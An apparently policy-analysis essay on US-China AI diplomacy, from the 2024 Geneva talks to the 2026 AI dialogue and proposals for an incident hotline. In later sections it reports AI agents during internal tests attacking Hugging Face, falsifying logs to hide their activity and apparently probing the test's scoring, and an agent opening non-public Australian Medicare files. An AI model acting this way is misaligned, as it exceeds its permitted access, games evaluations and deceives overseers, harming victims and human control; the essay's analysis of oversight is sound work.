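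The American statement also doesn't say what the misuse was, and Watson did not elaborate, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). Geopolitechs guesses at surveillance, disinformation and human rights, but the briefing before the talks suggests something broader. An official said there that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and national security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that the talks would let Washington voice its concerns directly, according to BusinessLive's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). The military reading has better evidence because it comes from an official who knew the plans. Both readings could be right, though, and if surveillance did come up, both delegations did what Brookings had warned them against.

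The summaries may omit points of agreement as well as disputes. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, but The Japan Times reported that both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war.

### Where the agendas failed to meet

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives the fullest account from inside the room, based on conversations with four people who attended. They said the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese proposed joint research and development projects. The Americans had publicly refused to discuss either subject, so the Chinese were asking for things that the American delegates had no authority to give.

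This recollection deserves some caution. Every source The Times names is American or works in America. The recollection also describes a large American delegation arriving with high hopes, which is hard to reconcile with a delegation of about nine officials and a press briefing that promised nothing. Perhaps the officials hoped for more than they admitted in public, or their disappointment grew in hindsight. The part about export controls is more reliable, because the Chinese account confirms that China raised them.

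Chinese officials had reasons to care more about chips than about runaway AI. Project Syndicate reports that many Chinese experts saw the risks as abstract or distant, while the chip restrictions were already hurting Chinese companies. Some suspected that Washington was using talk of safety to keep China in second place. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Times that the Chinese "naturally" regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Congress also gave the Chinese more reason for suspicion. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) recounts that on 8 May, six days before the meeting, House members from both parties unveiled a bill to restrict exports of AI systems themselves. The bill would also have let the Commerce Department stop Americans from working with foreigners on AI systems that it judged a security risk.

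It is less clear whether the Chinese delegates really thought the danger was academic. Sullivan believes they did, because Chinese policy focused on using AI in the economy and few people in Beijing expected AGI soon. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI, at a British summit in November 2023. But a government can sign such a declaration and still rank the risk far below its supply of chips. Sullivan and Remler could both be right if the delegates understood the American argument but saw no reason to give anything up because of it.

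The two sides disagreed less openly about the United Nations. China wanted the UN to lead on rules for AI, partly, according to an analysis in China-US Focus, to prevent American companies or the American government from having a decisive influence over them. This position also appeals to developing countries that have no leading AI companies. Washington put most of its effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China. It had also led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, but its account of the Geneva talks refers only to "global consensus" and does not mention the UN. The two delegations could hardly have settled the issue themselves, since it concerned every other member of the UN.

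### What seven hours could achieve

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan concedes that the meeting "didn't produce any significant results", but he calls holding it an important step and says that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. He served in the government that arranged the talks, so his concession is stronger evidence than his praise. Neither he nor the two official summaries list the areas of risk.

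The Geneva talks may have helped the negotiations on the November 2024 statement, in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but did not start them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official discussions modest and names this statement as the most significant of them. By Sullivan's account, the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have started well before Geneva, and probably before the Woodside summit.

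The Geneva talks produced very little compared with the older agreements with Moscow. Neither government agreed to notify the other of anything. They set up no emergency line, although The Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had seemed serious in California about having one. The two sides offered only the weakest kind of transparency, in which each described its own measures against AI risk.

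The delegates could not have achieved much of this, whatever they said. They had no mandate for a deal, their governments disagreed about whether export controls were a proper subject, and neither delegation's list included the companies that build frontier models. But the delegates could have named a permanent contact in each capital, picked two or three risks to study, or set a date for the next meeting. The official summaries record none of these. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington told Xu and Yang that opening a channel was "ground enough" to call the meeting constructive, which is a fair standard for a first meeting if a second one follows.

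### Why no second round followed under Biden

Both governments said they wanted to continue the talks. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said so in June 2024. On 27 and 28 August, Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing, and the two agreed on arrangements for a second round, according to Xinhua's *Wang Yi, Jake Sullivan discuss new round of interaction* (2024). But Beijing said only that the round would take place "at an appropriate time", as The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* reported. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025. It is unclear which side failed to set a date.

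People in both countries have blamed the dispute over chips. The American participants complain that their counterparts kept returning to export controls, while Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University told Xu and Yang that American "suppression and containment" had made the dialogue harder. Either account explains why the Geneva meeting was unproductive, but not very well why the talks stopped, because China agreed to a second round in August, when Washington had shown no sign of giving way.

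Sullivan offers a different reason. He told The Times that Xi and Wang sincerely accepted the need for cooperation, but that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and they expected the process to take a long time. This is one side's reading of the other, and it conveniently leaves Washington blameless, but it is consistent with a promise to meet at an appropriate time.

The American presidential election, ten weeks after the August agreement, may also have weakened China's interest in the dialogue. As early as 21 May 2024, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. Chinese officials who saw the same risk had little reason to put effort into the talks. None of the participants quoted here gives this reason, so it remains an inference. The statement on nuclear weapons may also have taken up the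 diplomats' attention that autumn. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks before the presidents agreed on the statement in Lima on 16 November.

Beijing felt little urgency, and the US administration had five months left in office. Together, these facts explain the missing second round better than the chip dispute does, because Beijing could let the time run out without having to refuse a meeting.

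Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to pick up the dialogue and found them more laissez-faire and not particularly interested. He is a political opponent of Trump's, but Geopolitechs also describes the administration that took office in January 2025 as lukewarm about talks on AI safety. The two governments kept negotiating about AI, but mostly over chip exports and access to compute.

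## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

The two governments returned to discussing the dangers of AI in May 2026, two years after Geneva, when President Trump paid a state visit to Beijing. Bessent gave the first news of this on 14 May, when he told CNBC that the two countries would start talking about AI and draw up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. The Greek news site Insider, which reported the interview, mentioned as background that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, had worried many people in Washington. Insider also wrote that the two governments had signed the protocol, but Bessent had said only that they would draw it up.

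Little about the planned dialogue appeared in writing. The White House issued a fact sheet on Trump's visit on 17 May. An agency summary of it in Hindustan Times, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers subjects including new trade and investment boards, beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft, but does not mention AI. China confirmed the plan on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a question at the daily briefing, said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's report of his remarks, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date, agenda or delegates' names for the dialogue.

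Academics disagreed about how much the summit achieved. A commentary published by Fudan University (2026) credited it with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Wang's assessment fits the situation in May better, because the only thing the two presidents had produced on AI was an intention to talk.

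Reuters reported on 21 July that the talks were coming, according to Asia Times (2026), which expected the September summit in Washington to focus on the risks of frontier models and on intellectual property. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month. Bessent had told CNBC in May that the US could have constructive talks with China because the US was ahead. People on both sides could therefore present the dialogue at home as a sign of the other's weakness, which probably made it easier to accept.

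### From New York to the White House

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic negotiations, met on 20 September at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制* that they talked for several hours about tariffs, critical minerals and AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed to set up an AI dialogue, and that Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI events, including ones that affect national security. Bessent thought it very important for the world's two leading AI powers to be more transparent with each other.

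The Chinese account was much shorter. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a Xinhua report on economic and trade consultations that gives AI one sentence, at the end. But this meeting was evidently the first round of the new dialogue, because both governments wrote a few days later about the "next exchange".

Two days after the New York talks, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he was renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington began the next day and lasted until 25 September.

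### An SI Dialogue and an AI Dialogue

The two governments published separate texts about the summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) went online at 11:30 p.m. on 25 September. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), followed on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from the White House and from China's State Council. The State Council's English wording is the same as Xinhua's.

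| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
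| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The texts are nearly identical apart from the name, so negotiators must have agreed on the wording. This is a change from Geneva, where the two summaries had little in common beyond describing the meeting as constructive.

The White House also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "SI". The Chinese text mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry seemed to decline the term politely. It said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and its statement still used "artificial intelligence".

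The difference in names matters less than it might seem to. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, and a dialogue about that alone would exclude every model now in use. But Trump uses "SI" for all AI. He told reporters that "artificial" suggests the technology is fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. As long as American officials follow his usage, both names cover the same subject. A later administration, or an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident, could still argue that an ordinary AI model was not superintelligent and so did not count.

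The American wording, "by November", allowed a meeting in October and, read strictly, made the start of November the deadline, while the Chinese wording, "in November", fixed the month. On 10 November, Bessent described the exchange of testing methods as still to come, so the Chinese wording turned out to be more realistic.

Judging from the copy in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House placed the agreement under a heading about making the world safer for Americans. It comes right after Trump's call for arms control talks with Russia and China. Trade and investment have a separate heading. In the Chinese list, the AI dialogue is item seven, after cooperation against drug smuggling and before the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The order may mean nothing, but it doesn't suggest Beijing wanted to present AI as the main result of the visit.

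Neither passage on AI names the officials in charge, says how often they will meet, or commits either government to share specific information with the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the Americans had not explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel.

### What the two presidents want from it

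Trump approved the dialogue but rejected the idea that it should restrain American companies. Weeks before the summit, he had asked them not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Shortly before Xi's visit, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. He sounded more ambitious when he welcomed Xi on 24 September, saying that decisions about "security, technology and super intelligence" could promote peace and prosperity for decades, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

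Two days later, after the agreement had been published, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, which is longer than most of researchers' published estimates.

These statements conflict less than they appear to, because a president who wants no brakes can still accept an exchange of views and a channel for warnings, which are only confidence-building measures. Trump's position is harder to reconcile with Bessent's. Bessent argued in May that the American lead made talks possible, and in September that the two countries needed more transparency, but Trump treats the same lead as a reason against openness. If American officials follow the president on this, they will have little to offer in the talks beyond general descriptions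 of their policies, which the Chinese delegates already heard in Geneva in 2024.

Xi has repeated his demand that people stay in control of AI. At the White House on 24 September, he said, "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good," and asked that AI remain "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). He used almost the same words in Shenzhen in November.

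Xi's formula sounds more cautious than anything Trump said that week, a contrast several news reports drew, but it sets a goal without saying how to reach it. Xi did not propose a limit on training, a test that a model must pass, or a way for one country to tell whether the other's systems are under control. In the reported remarks, he did not ask anyone to slow down either. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it was may therefore be partly right, in that neither president asked his own companies to give anything up.

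### The agenda in Bessent's speech

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that his government had begun the work "at President Trump's direction". He said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

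He did not list the shared risks in the reported parts of the speech. His remarks in May suggest that one of them is a criminal or terrorist group with a model that can attack computer systems. This is a sensible place to begin because such a group could harm either country, and neither government has to accuse the other to discuss it.

Testing before release means giving an unfinished model dangerous or difficult tasks under controlled conditions. Testers might ask it to find and exploit a software flaw, or check whether it stays within limits set by its operators. A testing method consists of the tasks, the tools the model may use, and the scoring rules. Two governments can compare methods without sharing their models or test results.

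This would be a modest kind of transparency, because a shared method doesn't let one side check what the other has built. It could still make later warnings easier to understand. If Chinese officials reported that a model had passed a certain level of hacking skill, the Americans would know what the level meant. They could also run the same test on the models that many Chinese companies release for anyone to download.

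The exchange has limits that the speech did not address. A detailed test of hacking ability shows the other side which weaknesses the testers worry about, and a developer could use the tasks to train a model to hack better. The testing process that Washington created in June is classified, so Bessent's officials could share only part of what they know. The companies that run many of the best tests would also have to agree. The easiest methods to exchange are probably those that researchers have already published, which would be worth much less.

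The two governments' language is closest on human judgment, where Bessent's phrase is nearly the same as Xi's. The phrase could refer to weapons, as the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi did, but Bessent applied it to AI as a whole. In that broader sense, it could cover how much AI companies should let their models do without supervision, including building the next model. Neither side has said publicly which meaning it intends.

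Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) summarizes his speech as an appeal for cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and reports no remarks by him on the AI dialogue.

### Why it matters that economic officials lead

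Security officials and diplomats led the Geneva talks, but the new dialogue is led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier, who spend most of their time together on tariffs, farm goods and minerals.

Attaching the AI dialogue to regular trade negotiations has clear advantages. He Lifeng far outranks the Chinese official who led the 2024 talks, which matters because junior officials are allowed to say little on their own. He Lifeng and Bessent also have other reasons to keep meeting, so the dialogue can use meetings that are already scheduled, whereas the Biden-era talks never got a date for a second round.

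The drawback is that the AI talks now depend on how trade is going. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials who lead the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs, and either government could cancel a round of AI talks in protest, much as Beijing left the cybersecurity working group in 2014.

Economic officials are also well placed to bargain over chips, the subject that took over the Geneva meeting. UDN reported Greer as saying that the discussion of AI on 20 September had not touched on American export controls. That is an improvement, although He's team may have had no need to raise the controls under AI when they could raise them with the same people under trade. The two subjects may also be hard to keep apart for long. Bessent's Treasury helped draft the chip restrictions Washington issued in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi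 embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A Chinese negotiator may find it odd to discuss shared dangers with the head of a department that has just helped cut off his country's access to computing power.

Another problem is that neither the US Treasury nor a Chinese vice premier's trade team tests AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI companies do that work. Reports of the New York talks name trade negotiators and no AI specialists. Negotiators hardly need specialists to agree that a dialogue should exist, but an exchange of testing methods will not make progress until people who run the tests take part. The lack of expertise was less of a problem in Geneva, where technical agencies participated.

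Defence officials have a separate track. The Chinese text mentions, separately from the eight results, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Keeping the military out may help the AI dialogue, because China has often cut military contacts first when relations sour. But an AI agent that escaped human control in a military network would concern both tracks, and neither government has explained which would deal with it.

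### Shenzhen, and a round with no public record

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue, and he sat beside Trump when it opened. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected.

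Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more closely to guard against AI safety risks, Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for what the two governments call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which covers their relations in general, not only AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times reported this. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about trade, farmers, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of these reports mentions an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the incident channel. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told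 the newspaper that the two sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as agriculture.

The next round of the dialogue itself was supposed to follow a week later. A second UDN report gave the date as 27 November and said that both governments had confirmed it. Their teams, it said, had been settling the agenda and participants, in person and online, as part of the trade consultations. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of the meeting or its outcome.

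The silence has several possible explanations. The date comes from one report that quotes no official by name, so it may have been wrong or provisional. The chip restrictions may have led Beijing to postpone. The officials may also have met without announcing it. That would have some precedent, since the new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November and China's commerce ministry did not mention the meeting publicly until six days later. If the round was delayed, both governments missed the date they had published in September. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could set a new date.

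## The channel for AI incidents

*Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, calls the incident channel the most concrete result of the September summit, but describes the agreement only as "apparent". The White House fact sheet gives the channel one sentence, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese list gives it no more space. Bessent has since added that the line will be direct and for serious incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the two governments could notify each other of threats from AI, but not how.

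Almost everything else about the channel is open. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what each side should do after a warning. Neither government has published a deadline for warnings or a list of what a warning must contain. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash.

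Under the American proposal of September, the channel could carry warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Each country could also use it to tell the other that its own system had done something that might be taken for an attack. A government loses almost nothing by warning about a rogue program in a third country. Governments will find it much harder to admit to a rival that one of their own systems has broken into its network, though that message is the most likely to prevent a crisis.

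### From the company to its government

A warning depends on several steps. A company notices that something has gone wrong and tells its government, officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to warn the other government, and someone sends a message. The other government then has to assess the message and reply. If anyone involved is slow, the warning is late, and if the company doesn't notice the problem or doesn't report it, there is no warning.

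The company that runs an AI agent usually has the best records of what the agent did. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites, so the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer does. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, so that a government under attack can ask whether the other country knows anything about it.

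Next, the company has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, Lee and Hedlin point out, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The accord that American technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator, and it sets no deadlines. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report break-ins and other incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.

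Even a prompt report is useful only if someone on the receiving end can understand it. Lee and Hedlin write that the main US federal agency for testing AI, a Commerce Department centre now called CAISI, has an annual budget of $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

The Chinese government has more power over its companies, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently demanded safety tests and protections against loss of control. But the regulator shares oversight of AI with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and others, and China has no central body for AI safety. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of the same essay, adds that many of the best-qualified Chinese specialists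 work at private research institutes. They have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models or to read its internal logs.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where people in companies and universities understand AI systems but officials manage crises. She suggests beginning with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later.

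Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy give the fullest public design for the channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they want to start on the channel anyway because negotiating it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Starting negotiations now seems right, but opening the channel before companies are required to report incidents is riskier. If Beijing discovers an American AI agent in its networks and has received no warning, it may assume that Washington knew and kept quiet, when the company responsible had told nobody.

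### Which incidents should count

The proposed thresholds differ widely. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused, endangering life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

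Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Elmgren and Koh make a similar distinction and would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state from the channel. They would still include theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists, since neither government has to defend those acts.

Triolo's threshold could produce many messages, because agents now carry out long tasks online and some will access systems they shouldn't. Chan's threshold would keep the messages rare enough for senior officials to take them seriously, but it counts only serious physical or economic harm. An agent that quietly opens files at a Chinese ministry and breaks nothing would not meet it, even though to the ministry this looks exactly like espionage. A better test might be whether the other government, seeing only its own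 logs, would suspect an attack. This is close to the September proposal, and it would exclude a stray agent on a shopping site.

The two governments must also decide whether warnings should be required or voluntary. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, which is politically easier to agree on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. But a voluntary channel loses much of the benefit of notification, because a government can't conclude anything from silence if its rival never promised to warn it.

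### The message and the reply

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end of the line, with technical support from the Commerce Department's testing centre. The State Department already houses the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has experience running such an office. An AI version might have a director from the State Department and a deputy from the testing centre. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry working with the Cyberspace Administration, or possibly the Cyberspace Administration as the lead host. It has technical staff and is close to the political leadership, and in their plan it could pass a notice to specialists before the notice had gone up the political chain.

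Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team run the dialogue and negotiated the agreement, but at some point they would have to hand the work over. Triolo expects it to go to dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the two presidents could follow the model of the nuclear centres if they avoid its limitations.

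Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a line between the two militaries. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports his concern that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. One country's defensive system might respond automatically to a suspicious program, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are especially likely to lapse when relations worsen. Jiang's argument is strong for military AI systems, since a civilian regulator won't know what one has just done. But most of the known incidents of 2026 began in companies, which the militaries do not supervise. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would do both, creating a new standing dialogue on incidents and adapting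 the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

*Incident reporting*, an undated policy memo, proposes a short summary describing the model, the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, its effects, and the follow-up measures. The memo would allow 48 hours for this, which is reasonable for a complete account but much too long for a first warning about an agent that is still active. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts in a standard format and exclude arguments about blame and exchanges of intelligence.

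Jiang's proposal is more useful for the first few hours. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that his hotline would let a government say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. A government that has just learned of an intrusion often won't know whether it was accidental or unauthorized. If "under investigation" is an acceptable answer, it can send a message at once without making a claim it may later have to retract.

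The ban on discussing blame is harder to keep. A warning that an American agent has entered a Chinese network reveals to Beijing where the agent came from, and the victim will first ask whose agent it is. A workable ban would let the two sides identify the system and the company behind it, but leave intent and compensation to diplomats.

The receiver can search its own logs for the activity the message describes, disconnect the affected machines and send back anything the developer needs to stop the agent. It should confirm receipt quickly, even if an assessment takes days. For incidents that touch nuclear command systems, Sisson wants communication to reach both leaders quickly. She and Jiang think a government might then have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack, so a message that waits at a regulator's office would be no use. Godek and Elmgren also propose consultation and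 review after an incident, when the two sides could compare the warning with what investigators found.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills, and no one had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

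Both companies are American, so nobody had a reason to warn China. The table shows what Washington could truthfully have told Beijing if the victim had been a Chinese platform, the channel had been open, and OpenAI had immediately passed on everything it knew.

| Date | What people knew | What a message could have contained |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack was under way, but OpenAI had not connected it with its agents | Nothing |
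| 16 July | The victim had made the attack public | In reply to a Chinese question: American companies are checking their systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably done it, and moved to contain them | An American company's agents probably did this during a test; no official ordered it; the company is containing them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups published their investigations | How many agents took part, and the likely reason |

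The American government could not have sent a warning during the attack. The earliest useful message would have been a question from the victim, which is one reason to allow questions on the channel. An informative warning was not possible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. By then, a government that suspected a foreign state could have retaliated more than once.

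The reason took much longer to establish. The research organisation METR, one of the outside groups, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This explanation would have greatly reassured a suspicious government, but no one could have given it with much confidence in July. Waiting for a full explanation before using the channel would have delayed any message by another five weeks.

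The Hugging Face intrusion would easily meet Triolo's threshold, but it is less clear that it would meet Chan's. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, the answer depends on whether the intrusion endangered property and needed a large-scale response. Xiao sees the case as a sign of the value of international cooperation, because an open Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped to contain the agents. The example is a little weaker than it sounds, because anyone can download an open model, and no Chinese official had to agree to help.

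### The Medicare files

On 18 June, during another internal exercise at OpenAI, an agent opened non-public files in Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the agent opened records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes.

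Australia is a close ally of the United States, so it had little reason to suspect an American attack. A Chinese ministry that found the same traces in its logs would probably have suspected American intelligence. By September, Beijing might have protested, retaliated in secret or cancelled a round of talks. An explanation by then would have looked like an excuse, even if it was true.

A useful warning would have been short. It could have named the service and the date, and said that an American company's agent had opened the files during a test and that the company was checking whether the agent had reached any personal data. The assurance about patients could have followed after OpenAI investigated.

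The 84 days cover both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time that then passed before Canberra learned of it. Legal deadlines usually run from discovery, so they can shorten only the second delay. To shorten the first, companies would have to watch their agents more closely.

The thresholds also matter more here than they did for Hugging Face. A foreign program intruded into a government system, but nothing broke and no one was hurt, so the incident falls outside Chan's threshold and almost certainly outside Elmgren and Koh's definition. It meets Triolo's threshold if "either country" includes the victim's. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche considered a similar case involving sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times quotes his view that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was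 under way.

### How fast the law requires a report

Existing laws give companies anywhere from one hour to 15 days to report. The table below lists the main deadlines as first set in 2025 or, for New York, as finalized in 2026. The last column applies each deadline to the Hugging Face attack, as if the rule had covered it and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Latest date for a report |
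|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | 23 July |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed the code, to the EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 25 July |
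| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Operators of networks in China, to regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 20 July |

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code gives specific deadlines. China's deadlines apply only to incidents above a certain severity.

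The dates make the American rules look better than they are. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might fall under that clause because of the falsified logs, but the Medicare access seems harder to fit in. Reports under the law go to the state, which may pass them on to the federal government but does not have to.

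China's reporting rule sets much shorter deadlines, but it was not written with runaway AI agents in mind. It mainly requires operators to report harm to their own networks. If an agent from a laboratory in Hangzhou broke into an American hospital, the laboratory's own network might be unharmed, and the rule might not require a report. The rule would be more useful if the victim were Chinese, because the victim would have to tell the authorities within hours, and they could then ask Washington about it.

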